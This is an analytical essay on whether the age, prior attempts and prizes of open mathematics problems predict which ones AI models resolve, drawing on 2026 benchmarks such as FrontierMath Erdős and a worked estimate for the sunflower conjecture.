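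As of December 2026, OpenAI's claim to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem had strong formal support but was not generally accepted. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof and a Lean version, which GPT-6 Astra produced in 17 hours. The proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. OpenAI says that it establishes two of the four statements in the official problem description, and that either one would settle the problem. Liu says that a result with a force is not the Millennium problem, and he reports a dispute over whether the Lean statement matches the one in ordinary mathematics.

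The Clay Institute has been cautious. On 11 September its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled". On 4 December its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) referred to "claims" of a solution and announced no award. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, says the Navier–Stokes proof had not been verified as confidently as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* explains that the prize rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money.

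On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, blowup without any outside force, but their proof is less established. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside the team had checked it and that a numerical part it depends on was still unreleased.

A group of about 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize and thousands of times what OpenAI said it had spent on each of its ten results in August. If the proof is correct, these figures suggest that the problem was hard for the machine too, even with a good deal of help from earlier human work.

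That help came mainly from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many smooth layers into solutions that blow up. Their method worked for related equations, but the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the official conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work, and the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two men the heroes of the story.

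The problem's age is therefore a poor guide to what was left to do in September 2026. Mathematicians had wondered about smoothness since Jean Leray's work of 1934, but the proof rests mostly on progress from the last few years. Expert opinion had also shifted. Córdoba recalls that ten years earlier nobody thought the Navier–Stokes equations allowed a blowup. That began to change after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo presented strong evidence of a blowup in a simpler set of equations. By 2026, a hint to look for a blowup would have given an expert very little new information, whereas the same kind of hint would have helped a lot with the unit distance problem.

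The effort also shows that prize money cannot rank problems that all carry the same prize, or indicate which will be solved first. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. When the agents made progress on the simpler equations, it moved the others to Navier–Stokes. It has reported a solution to only one of the six, though the comparison is unfair to the other five because OpenAI reassigned their agents partway through.

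The rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been using OpenAI's models in their own work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its models helped improve them. If that data did help, the problem was harder for the agents alone than one would infer from the 88 hours.

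### Are disproofs easier for machines?

The unit distance, Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results all show that something people had hoped to prove, or had long believed, is false. Gowers had expected this kind of success to come first. When Bubeck told him about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof would have seemed to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened.

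One reason a machine might do better at disproofs than the human record suggests is that a counterexample is sometimes easy to check, so the machine can make many attempts and quickly discard the bad ones. This applies to the Jacobian conjecture but hardly to the other two problems, where the counterexample is an infinite sequence of point sets or a fluid flow, and verifying it takes a long argument.

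The other reason is that people mostly try to prove conjectures, so the total time spent on a conjecture overstates how hard anyone has tried to disprove it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 500 expert-years, the statement is false and people spent 475 of those years trying to prove it and only 25 trying to disprove it. The highest success rate consistent with their failure to disprove it then rises from 0.006 to 0.12 per expert-year, a factor of 20. The 475 years still provide a little evidence about how hard a disproof is, because a failed proof can show where a counterexample would have to be.

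Nobody knows beforehand which conjectures are false, so an evaluator can't simply apply this correction. An evaluator can, however, ask how much effort went into proving a conjecture and how much into refuting it. A conjecture that nearly everyone believed and few tried to refute leaves more room for a surprise than one that people tried both to prove and to refute.

A run of successful disproofs may also have nothing to do with the record and mean only that the machine is not yet good at proofs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 famous conjectures are false, and that a machine can disprove 30% of the false ones but prove only 1% of the true ones. It will produce 30 disproofs and 9 proofs, so more than three quarters of its successes will be disproofs. If a later machine can prove 10% of the true ones and is no better at disproofs, it will produce 90 proofs, and the share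 of disproofs will fall to a quarter.

Something like this may have happened during 2026. Liu lists the AI-assisted results that received the most public attention. Every result he names from May to September either refutes a conjecture or constructs an object that nobody had been able to find. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which experts were still examining in November. The two results he names from OpenAI's October release do neither, nor does the November result on the Riemann hypothesis. Because Liu selected results by the attention they received, and several still await verification, the pattern is only suggestive.

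The table adds two proofs from earlier sections to the famous cases. The last column gives what was known by early December 2026.

| Problem | What AI helped show | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | False | Nine mathematicians verified it |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | False | Lean and Isabelle |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Blowup is possible | Lean version from OpenAI; dispute over the statement |
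| Navier–Stokes, without a force | Blowup is possible | No outside check reported |
| Erdős problem #1196 | True | Experts, and a version in Lean |
| Erdős–Sós conjecture | True | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | Lean; statement and proof both certified |

The proof of #1196 came in April, a month before the unit distance disproof, so AI was not limited to counterexamples. But #1196 was much less famous. Among problems known to most mathematicians, the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of a proof, and it is strong evidence against the idea that AI could settle only false conjectures.

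It also surprised people who had been paying attention. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that in March Tao had said mathematicians were fairly sure the hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. He had more recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

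Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it in late November. If the proof is correct, the most famous open problem in mathematics came within reach of an unaided person and of a person working with Claude at about the same time.

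## Whether age, attempts and prizes predict which problems AI solves

The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures became test cases because AI had helped to resolve them. People rarely write about a famous conjecture that a model failed to resolve, so collecting more such cases can't show whether AI solves old or well-studied problems less often than others. Finding out requires fixing a list of problems in advance and counting the failures too.

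In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much guidance the model had, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models are rarely tested on the same problems. They designed FrontierMath Erdős to address these gaps.

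### Sixty-eight conjectures at $300 each

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He looked for the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and he required that a human proof or disproof of each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He set no upper limit on difficulty, and he calls the choice personal and subjective. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, so a single new idea might settle several.

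Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access, but it could use Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program accepted a submission only if it proved exactly the stated conjecture or its negation, so a model could succeed on a false conjecture by disproving it.

Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. A model that fails in this benchmark may have found no way to solve the problem, or it may have found one and run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

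A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, #74 and #126. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's score is 3%, but with only two successes, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. Astra also disproved #1 in the same run, but that result did not count because it cost $405.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings, and it also proved #548 and #571, bringing its total to five conjectures. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63, between two and five on each, and resolved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

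The total of five was soon out of date. By 29 October, 17 conjectures had solutions, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's October release solved many of them at once. But costs and failures were published only for Epoch AI's own attempts.

### The five results

- **#1** is about sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is one example, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.
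- **#74** is about infinite networks in which joined points must have different colours. Suppose that any *n* of the points need only two colours once a few links are deleted, where the permitted number of deletions grows very slowly with *n*. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three are enough if the growth is slow enough.
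- **#126** starts with *n* different whole numbers. One adds every pair and counts the primes that divide at least one of the sums. Erdős and Pál Turán had proved that there are at least a constant times ln *n* such primes, and Erdős asked for a bound that grows faster. Astra proved a constant times √*n*. Ignoring the constants, this raises the guarantee for a million numbers from about 14 primes to 1,000.
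- **#548**, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. If the points of a network have more than *k* − 2 neighbours on average, it should contain every tree with *k* points. Astra proved this.
- **#571**, from Erdős and Miklós Simonovits, asks how many links *n* points can have without containing a given two-colourable pattern. For many patterns the maximum grows like a power of *n*. Astra proved that every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 is the exponent for some pattern. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five solutions.

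The Erdős–Sós conjecture had been open for 64 years, and mathematicians had proved many special cases, but its proof turned out to be short. For a network with *n* points and *m* links, the proof adds up the number of neighbours of the first point over every ordering of the points. The total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. Induction shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the network, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both by *n*! gives an average of at most *k* − 2 neighbours per point, which is what the conjecture requires.

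The 64 years were therefore a poor guide to the length of the proof, but may have been a better one to how hard the idea was to find, since Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

### Age, prizes and earlier work

The table compares the five with four well-known conjectures on the list that Epoch AI's attempts had not resolved by 1 September. Some of those four may have had solutions by the end of October.

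| Conjecture | Year posed | Earlier work | Epoch AI's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1, different totals | 1931 | Lower bound of about 2^*n*/√*n*; examples down to 0.22 × 2^*n* | Disproof |
| #74, nearly two-colourable networks | By 1982 | Not described | Disproof |
| #126, primes dividing sums | After 1934 | Erdős and Turán's bound | Proof |
| #548, Erdős–Sós | 1962 | Many special cases | Proof |
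| #571, exponents | Not given | Many families of fractions | Proof |
| #52, sums and products of whole numbers | 1976 | Version for real numbers disproved in 2026 | Unresolved |
| #89, different distances in the plane | Not given | Guth and Katz's near-complete proof | Unresolved |
| #508, colouring the plane | Not given | Answer narrowed to 5, 6 or 7 | Unresolved |
| #20, sunflowers | Not given | Failed attempts, including Erdős's own | Unresolved |

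Earlier progress does not separate the conjectures Astra solved from those it didn't, since people had made a good deal of progress on some in both groups. Astra also solved Problem #1, which was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open and which he called "perhaps my first serious problem". The list includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, but Adamczewski and Bloom give no prize sums and date few of the unresolved conjectures, so their results alone don't show whether age or prize money distinguished the two groups.

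Five successes are too few to reveal any but an extreme pattern. Suppose 34 of the 68 conjectures carried a prize and prizes made no difference to Astra. The five solved conjectures would still all have prizes, or all lack them, about 5% of the time, and they would split four to one in either direction about 30% of the time. The successes do refute the claim that a problem with a long and discouraging record must be out of a machine's reach, because one counterexample is enough.

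### One system on two lists

A better test gives the same system two lists of problems with very different human records. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 statements of Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. These were small conjectures that contributors had noted beside the encyclopedia's entries, and nobody had selected them for importance. *OEIS Open* (2026) later tested models on the same 492 conjectures and required proofs in Lean.

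| System | Conjectures about sequences | Erdős conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26% of 492, at up to $50 each | None of Bloom's 68, at up to $300 each |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% of 100, at up to $200 each | None of Bloom's 68, at up to $300 each |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% of 492 | 2.5% of 353 |

All three systems did much worse on the Erdős conjectures. Claude Fable 5 solved none of Bloom's 68, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it had even a 5% chance on each. So an expert who knows the record well can pick out a group of problems that is much harder for current models than an unselected group. This is the clearest evidence that the human record has some value for predicting which problems machines can solve.

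The comparison can't show which part of the record was predictive, because Bloom used his own judgement as well as each problem's history. The lists also differ in subject and in how much Lean a solution needs.

The choice of problems also partly explains why the older models scored zero. People had been using GPT-5.5 on Erdős problems since at least May, and Bloom chose only problems that were still open in August 2026, after both people and machines had failed to solve them. Any problem that GPT-5.5 could solve easily had probably been solved already.

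AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had put into Lean, including parts and variants of the same problem, and resolved nine. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write Lean proofs, corrected them using Lean's error messages, and stopped working on a problem after 3,000 rounds. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, of which four were clearly resolved.

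Two of the nine statements date from 1970, one from 1981 and six from 1992 to 1996, the last years of Erdős's life. Tsoukalas and colleagues give dates only for the statements their system resolved, so we can't tell from this whether recent problems are easier for AI, perhaps because fewer people had worked on them. If most of the 353 also date from the 1990s, we would expect most of the resolved ones to date from then even if age made no difference.

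The success rates of 2.5% here and 3% for Astra are not comparable, because Astra is a later model and was tested on a harder list, with a different budget and different stopping rules.

The problems in the First Proof project, by contrast, have no record of human failure. Working mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research that they had answered but never posted online. Tao reports that for seven of the ten, at least one of four AI systems produced a passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. That is far above any score on Bloom's list. The gap is partly due to the rules, since First Proof counted the best of four systems and used human referees instead of Lean. But a higher score is also what one would expect if problems that people can solve are easier for machines.

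### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's other collection should be well suited to testing the proxies, because contributors estimated attempts and solving times before any model had tried the problems. By the end of July 2026, it contained 50 problems in four tiers. Above the lowest tier, a "solid result" would satisfy a strong researcher as a typical piece of work, a "major advance" would interest people across a field as broad as number theory, and a "breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem.

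In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, board members disagree about how well a problem's history indicates its difficulty. Dan Romik calls a problem's open status a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty. Bloom is more cautious. He hopes that serious study by others means the problems are at least somewhat difficult, but points out that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until somebody found a simple proof.

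Too few problems have been solved to compare the tiers usefully, and it is not always clear whether people or AI solved them. In August Epoch AI credited people with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a finite group, but one of the solvers said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI later introduced a "human + AI" label that covers such cases, and it suggests counting them as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. With so few solutions, a change in labelling can alter the results.

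Ratings can also change. In March, Epoch AI dropped a problem for which AI had generated a solution, after deciding that no solution would be worth publishing. In July, it dropped another that it no longer considered notable enough. These may well be sensible corrections to a benchmark, but anyone testing whether expert ratings predict AI's successes has to keep the original ratings, because otherwise the test would leave out the problems that experts had overrated.

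Epoch AI guesses that 10–40% of the problems cannot be solved in the required form. Most of them ask for an object with certain properties, and the object may not exist. A problem that can't be solved in that form gets older while people keep failing to solve it, so it may also get a high difficulty rating. Every machine will fail to solve it too, which makes the ratings look more accurate than they are.

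Suppose experts rate 25 problems as easy and 25 as hard, and ten of the hard ones have no solution. A machine that solves one in five of the solvable problems, regardless of rating, will solve five of the easy ones (20%) and three of the hard ones (12%). The gap comes entirely from the impossible problems, so it isn't evidence that the ratings predict which solvable problems are harder for the machine. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this distortion by accepting disproofs.

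### Open problems in papers that used AI

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, took a broader approach. They collected all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted on one large server between 1 March and 20 August 2026, and had GPT-5.6 Terra look for statements by the authors about their use of AI. In 1,712 papers, AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems:

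| Outcome, according to the papers | Records |
|---|---|
| Conjecture proved | 329 |
| Conjecture disproved | 181 |
| Partly resolved | 93 |
| Still open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The papers give a year of origin for only 329 of the 717 problems (the match with the number of proofs is a coincidence). Of these, 68 date from before 1990, 24 from the 1990s, and 237 from 2000 or later, including 36 from 2026. Most of the dated problems are therefore young, but we can't tell whether the young ones were easier, because mathematicians pose new questions all the time and we don't know how many problems of each age people tried.

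The success rate also seems no lower for old problems. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest problems that papers claimed to have fully resolved, and all 50 date from before 1990. At least 50 of the 68 problems from that period, or 74%, therefore count as resolved, compared with 71% of all 717. Taken at face value, this would mean that age has no predictive value.

The high success rates for old and new problems alike mostly reflect which attempts get written up, because people usually write a paper after they have found something. A mathematician who asks a model about a conjecture from 1935 and gets nothing useful has no paper to post.

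The labels are also unreliable, because they rest on the authors' own claims and nobody checked the mathematics. The oldest problem on the list, dated 1913, is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which was presumably proved long ago, since it is called a theorem. The list also includes the primitive set conjecture that Lichtman proved in 2022, because a 2026 paper gave a new proof. It counts the sum-product conjecture twice because two papers claimed to disprove it.

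Even the number of papers depends on what counts as a contribution. Jin and colleagues found that 24% of the August preprints disclosed some use of AI and 14% disclosed a substantive use. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives nearly the same figure for any use, 25%, but only 6% for a substantial contribution by AI.

### How the evidence is skewed

Nearly all of this evidence omits some failed attempts. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Jiang and colleagues class Tao's wiki as an observational register, which records what people chose to report, whereas First Proof is a fixed set of problems. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts at its Open Problems in June 2026.

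OpenAI's October release could help if the company published the failures in as much detail as the successes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 372 open problems among the 722 papers, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 the model had attempted. With the age and history of all 4,000, researchers could compare the problems it solved with the ones it did not, using a far larger sample than any benchmark provides.

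The benchmarks have a different weakness: people chose their problems using the same proxies being tested. Bloom's list contains mostly problems that many mathematicians have studied, and Epoch AI's lowest tier excludes anything less than ten years old. If a model could solve 30% of neglected problems and 3% of well-studied ones, the history of attempts would predict success well. But on a list of only well-studied problems, the model's success rate would be about 3% throughout, and the history would seem to predict nothing.

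The way problems are selected for a list can reverse the apparent effect of age. Suppose an expert lists only problems that are very old or clearly very hard. The recent problems on the list will all be very hard, while some of the old ones will be only moderately hard. A model might do better on the old problems for this reason alone, even if old problems are generally harder than recent ones.

### A study that could decide

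A proper study would group all the open problems in a large collection by age and by how much they have been studied, then draw a random sample from each group. Age and effort usually go together, so only problems that are old but neglected, or recent but well studied, can show which of the two matters. The effect of prizes would need to be separated out in the same way. Specialists would estimate how much effort had gone into each problem before any model tried it. Other people would rate each problem's difficulty without being told its age, prize or history, although they may already know some of the problems.

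The organisers would then give every model the same budget and number of attempts, accept both proofs and disproofs, and publish every failure. To separate mathematical difficulty from the difficulty of writing Lean, they could have referees read ordinary proofs for part of the sample, as First Proof does.

The study should also include recent problems that people have solved but not yet published. The central question is how much human failure should lower a machine's estimated chance of success, and answering it requires comparing problems people failed to solve with similar ones they solved. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős each provide one half of this comparison, but they use different rules, and nobody has matched their problems for similarity.

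Such a study would be affordable. It would need about 140 problems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% for neglected problems and 5% for well-studied ones. At $300 per problem, one attempt at all 280 would cost at most $84,000 for each model, well under half of what Epoch AI spent on its attempts with Astra. If the rates were 6% and 2%, which is closer to what models achieved on Erdős's problems in 2026, the study would need about 375 problems of each kind, more than Bloom's website could supply.

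## What a machine's own attempts and a problem's structure add to the estimate

Until someone runs such a study, an evaluator can still measure one model on one problem by running the model several times and counting the successes. This works because a model can start afresh on each run, and nobody can do the same with mathematicians because they remember their earlier attempts.

### Counting attempts

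Adamczewski and Bloom report repeated attempts of this kind by GPT-6 Astra on the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. The table's third column gives the range of success rates per attempt that fit each count. If the true rate were outside that range, a result so extreme would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Conjecture | Successes | Rates that fit | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | 61–100% | $47 to $271 |
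| #126 | 4 of 4 | 47–100% | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | 10–90% | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | 2–86% | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | 2–86% | $617 |
| Any conjecture with three failures | 0 of 3 | 0–63% | – |
| Any conjecture with five failures | 0 of 5 | 0–45% | – |

A few failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If a model has a chance *p* of success at each attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 63%, that probability is still 5% for three attempts, so three failures only set an upper limit of 63% on *p* at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 straight failures, which would cost nearly $18,000 per conjecture at $300 an attempt.

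Astra's 172 failures on 56 other conjectures are more informative when taken together. They put its average chance of success per attempt on those conjectures below about 1.7%. But the group could still include one or two conjectures that Astra would resolve on one attempt in three.

The two results of 1 in 3 probably overstate Astra's chance of success on those problems. Suppose sixty conjectures each had a 1% chance per attempt. Three attempts at each would produce about two successes, and each would appear in the table as "1 of 3". The results for #74 and #126 are much harder to attribute to luck. Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of #126 do too. Erdős asked several times for a better bound in #126, yet at least three different elementary arguments give one.

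Costs vary a good deal even among attempts at the same conjecture. With a $100 limit, only two of the six attempts at #74 would have finished, and none of those at #126. These counts are approximate because the model had access to its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly.

An earlier experiment made many more attempts per problem, on problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems. A single run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. After 132 failures on each problem, the upper limit on the success rate for any one of them is 2.2%.

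Even that doesn't separate "very unlikely" from "impossible". Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Such a model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average and needs 709 attempts for an even chance of a success. Someone who could run that many would have good reason to call the problem solvable.

Asking a model how hard a problem looks would take much less work than having it attempt the problem, but its answer may mostly repeat the human record. The commentator Dean W. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thinks models underestimate what they can do because they learned from so much text about the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024.

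### One model and one budget

Before Astra, an evaluator would have had no reason to pick out #74 as easy, because the other four models in the benchmark had all failed at it. Astra resolved it every time for less than the $300 those models were allowed. The failures accurately reflected what those four models could do, but they were almost no help in predicting how the next model would do.

Astra's own failures became outdated just as fast. Of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, 12 had solutions by 29 October. OpenAI's October release supplied many of these solutions, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If Astra had made three more attempts at each of the 63, at the highest average success rate consistent with its failures, it would have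 resolved about three of them.

One model's failures predict another's better when both are from the same generation. Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems solved by any group were solved by at least two. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other group solved. If one model fails many times, its contemporaries with the same tools will probably struggle too.

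### Features of the problem

An evaluator can also look at the problem itself. Five features seem to have mattered in the cases so far, though someone who picks features after seeing the results will always find some that fit.

| Feature | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable witness, one object that settles the question | Jacobian counterexample; Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Six Schur groups, still open | Good, if the object exists and isn't too large |
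| A known finite reduction | Four-colour theorem; Keller's conjecture | R(5,5), finite but unaffordable | Good for SAT solvers, little tested for language models |
| A neglected direction | Unit distance conjecture | #548 and #571, proved as conjectured | Moderate |
| Useful tools in a distant field | Unit distance conjecture; #1196 | #126, with elementary proofs | Moderate, but hard to see beforehand |
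| Missing formal libraries, which make a problem harder | Unit distance conjecture in Lean | Riemann hypothesis, formalised anyway | Good, but only where the test requires a formal proof |

A problem that one finite object could settle is not necessarily easy for a machine. Such a witness is easy to check, but someone still has to find it, and it may not exist. FrontierMath Erdős contains at least four conjectures of this kind. For example, a single convex polygon of the right kind would refute #97, and a single whole number above 24 with a certain property would prove #647. Astra resolved none of the four, and none of its five solutions consisted of one finite object.

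It is also easy to exaggerate how neglected a direction was. Astra's answer to #74 was the opposite of what Erdős and his co-authors suspected, so that direction may well have been neglected. Its disproof of #1 fits this explanation less well. Erdős believed the conjecture, but other people had worked on examples that suggested it was false, without managing to disprove it.

The evidence on distant tools comes mainly from experts reading finished proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof uses many things people "had toyed with" but had never put together. His observation is useful for understanding the model, but nobody could have listed those ideas before the proof existed.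 An evaluator can, however, ask beforehand whether everyone who tried the problem came from the same field.

Giving a model more literature doesn't reliably help it find such tools. Web search is the most likely reason for ChatGPT Agent's 14 extra problems. But an offline library of papers didn't change models' scores on the conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, perhaps because those conjectures depend less on obscure results.

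The state of Lean's library may also help explain where AI has succeeded. The Russian-language report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) says that AlphaProof Nexus has succeeded mostly in areas where Lean's library is well developed and where a long argument splits into separate tasks. Astra's results look similar. Adamczewski and Bloom describe its arguments for #74 and #126 as elementary, and #548 also had a short proof. This may mean that Astra is best at short elementary arguments, or only that those were the ones it could write in Lean for a few hundred dollars.

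The subject of a conjecture may also matter. About 18 of the 68 concern graphs or families of sets, and Astra resolved three of those but only two of the other 50. This is weak evidence, because if subject made no difference, at least three of the five successes would still be in that group about 11% of the time.

### Human and machine difficulty on solved tasks

On tasks with known answers, researchers can compare human and machine difficulty directly. They often use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, a test taker of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

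The method places all questions on one scale, but that scale applies only to the group that took the test. Fitting it separately to models and to people gives two scales, and the correlation between them is a version of the *r* in the earlier toy calculation.

*RIDE* (2025) compared models' accuracy on mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The rank correlation was −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the difficulty rating rose. *RIDE* also used item response theory to estimate difficulty from the answers of 35 models, and these estimates agreed with the human ratings to a similar degree. It concluded that difficulty for models and difficulty for people are related but not equivalent.

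School tests give less consistent results. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability that models gave to the correct answer with the share of test takers who got it right. On the reading questions with the best agreement, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds had significant negative correlations, meaning that models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability when more children got the question wrong. Neither model size nor model family had a clear effect.

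Expert ratings were also consistent with model results on harder mathematics. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, models solved more of the problems in the lower tiers, which experts had rated easier.

These studies make both extremes, *r* = 0 and *r* = 1, look unlikely for mathematics in general. But a figure such as 0.5 can't be assumed to hold for open problems, partly because they all come from the hard end of the human scale, and a correlation shrinks over only part of the range. If human and machine difficulty both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation among the tenth of problems hardest for people is about 0.23.

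Training may also be part of why the tasks people find hard tend to be hard for models too. People write more about problems that many of them can solve, so a model has probably seen more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. That doesn't apply to an open problem, which has no solution to learn from. School test questions can also be ranked by how many people answered them correctly, but nobody has solved an open problem, so people have to guess how open problems rank.

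### A worked estimate for the sunflower conjecture

One example is the sunflower conjecture, #20 on Bloom's list. The conjecture is that for each *k* there is a constant *c* such that any family of at least *c*^*n* sets, each with *n* elements, contains a sunflower of *k* sets. The question is how likely GPT-6 Astra was, as of 1 September 2026, to resolve it in one more attempt costing a few hundred dollars.

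The human record, including Erdős's own failure and his $1,000 prize, is discouraging, but it doesn't directly give the probability that a machine will solve the problem. It does provide a group of comparable problems, Bloom's 68 conjectures, on which Astra's results are known.

Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, every time. It resolved three more some of the time, say in one attempt out of three. Astra would fail three attempts in a row at a conjecture of this kind 30% of the time, so there were probably about four of them, or 6%. The simplest assumption is that Astra practically never resolves the rest. A single attempt would then have a chance of about 3% + 6%/3 = 5%, before considering anything specific to sunflowers.

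The table adjusts this in three steps. The factors for effort and structure are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Resolved every time | One time in three | Practically never | Next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures with a similar human record | 3% | 6% | 91% | 5% |
| Effort: more serious failures than most, so halve | 1.5% | 3% | 95.5% | 2.5% |
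| Structure: about families of sets, so raise by half | 2.3% | 4.5% | 93% | 4% |
| Trial runs: three failures | 0% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 0.5% |

The effort adjustment is modest because Bloom chose most of the 68 from problems that people had already studied heavily, and counting all of that effort again would double-count the evidence. The structural adjustment is modest too. The conjecture has no known finite reduction, and no single family of sets would prove or refute it, but the same was true of most of the conjectures that Astra resolved. The conjecture does involve only finite sets, and Astra did somewhat better on conjectures of that kind.

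The trial runs change the estimate most. The table assumes three completed attempts at this conjecture, a typical number for unresolved ones. Taken alone, three failures are compatible with a success rate of 63%. Given that few conjectures of this standard are easy for Astra, however, the failures cut the estimate from 4% to about 0.5%. They show that Astra doesn't resolve this conjecture every time, and they make it much less likely that this is one it resolves one time in three.

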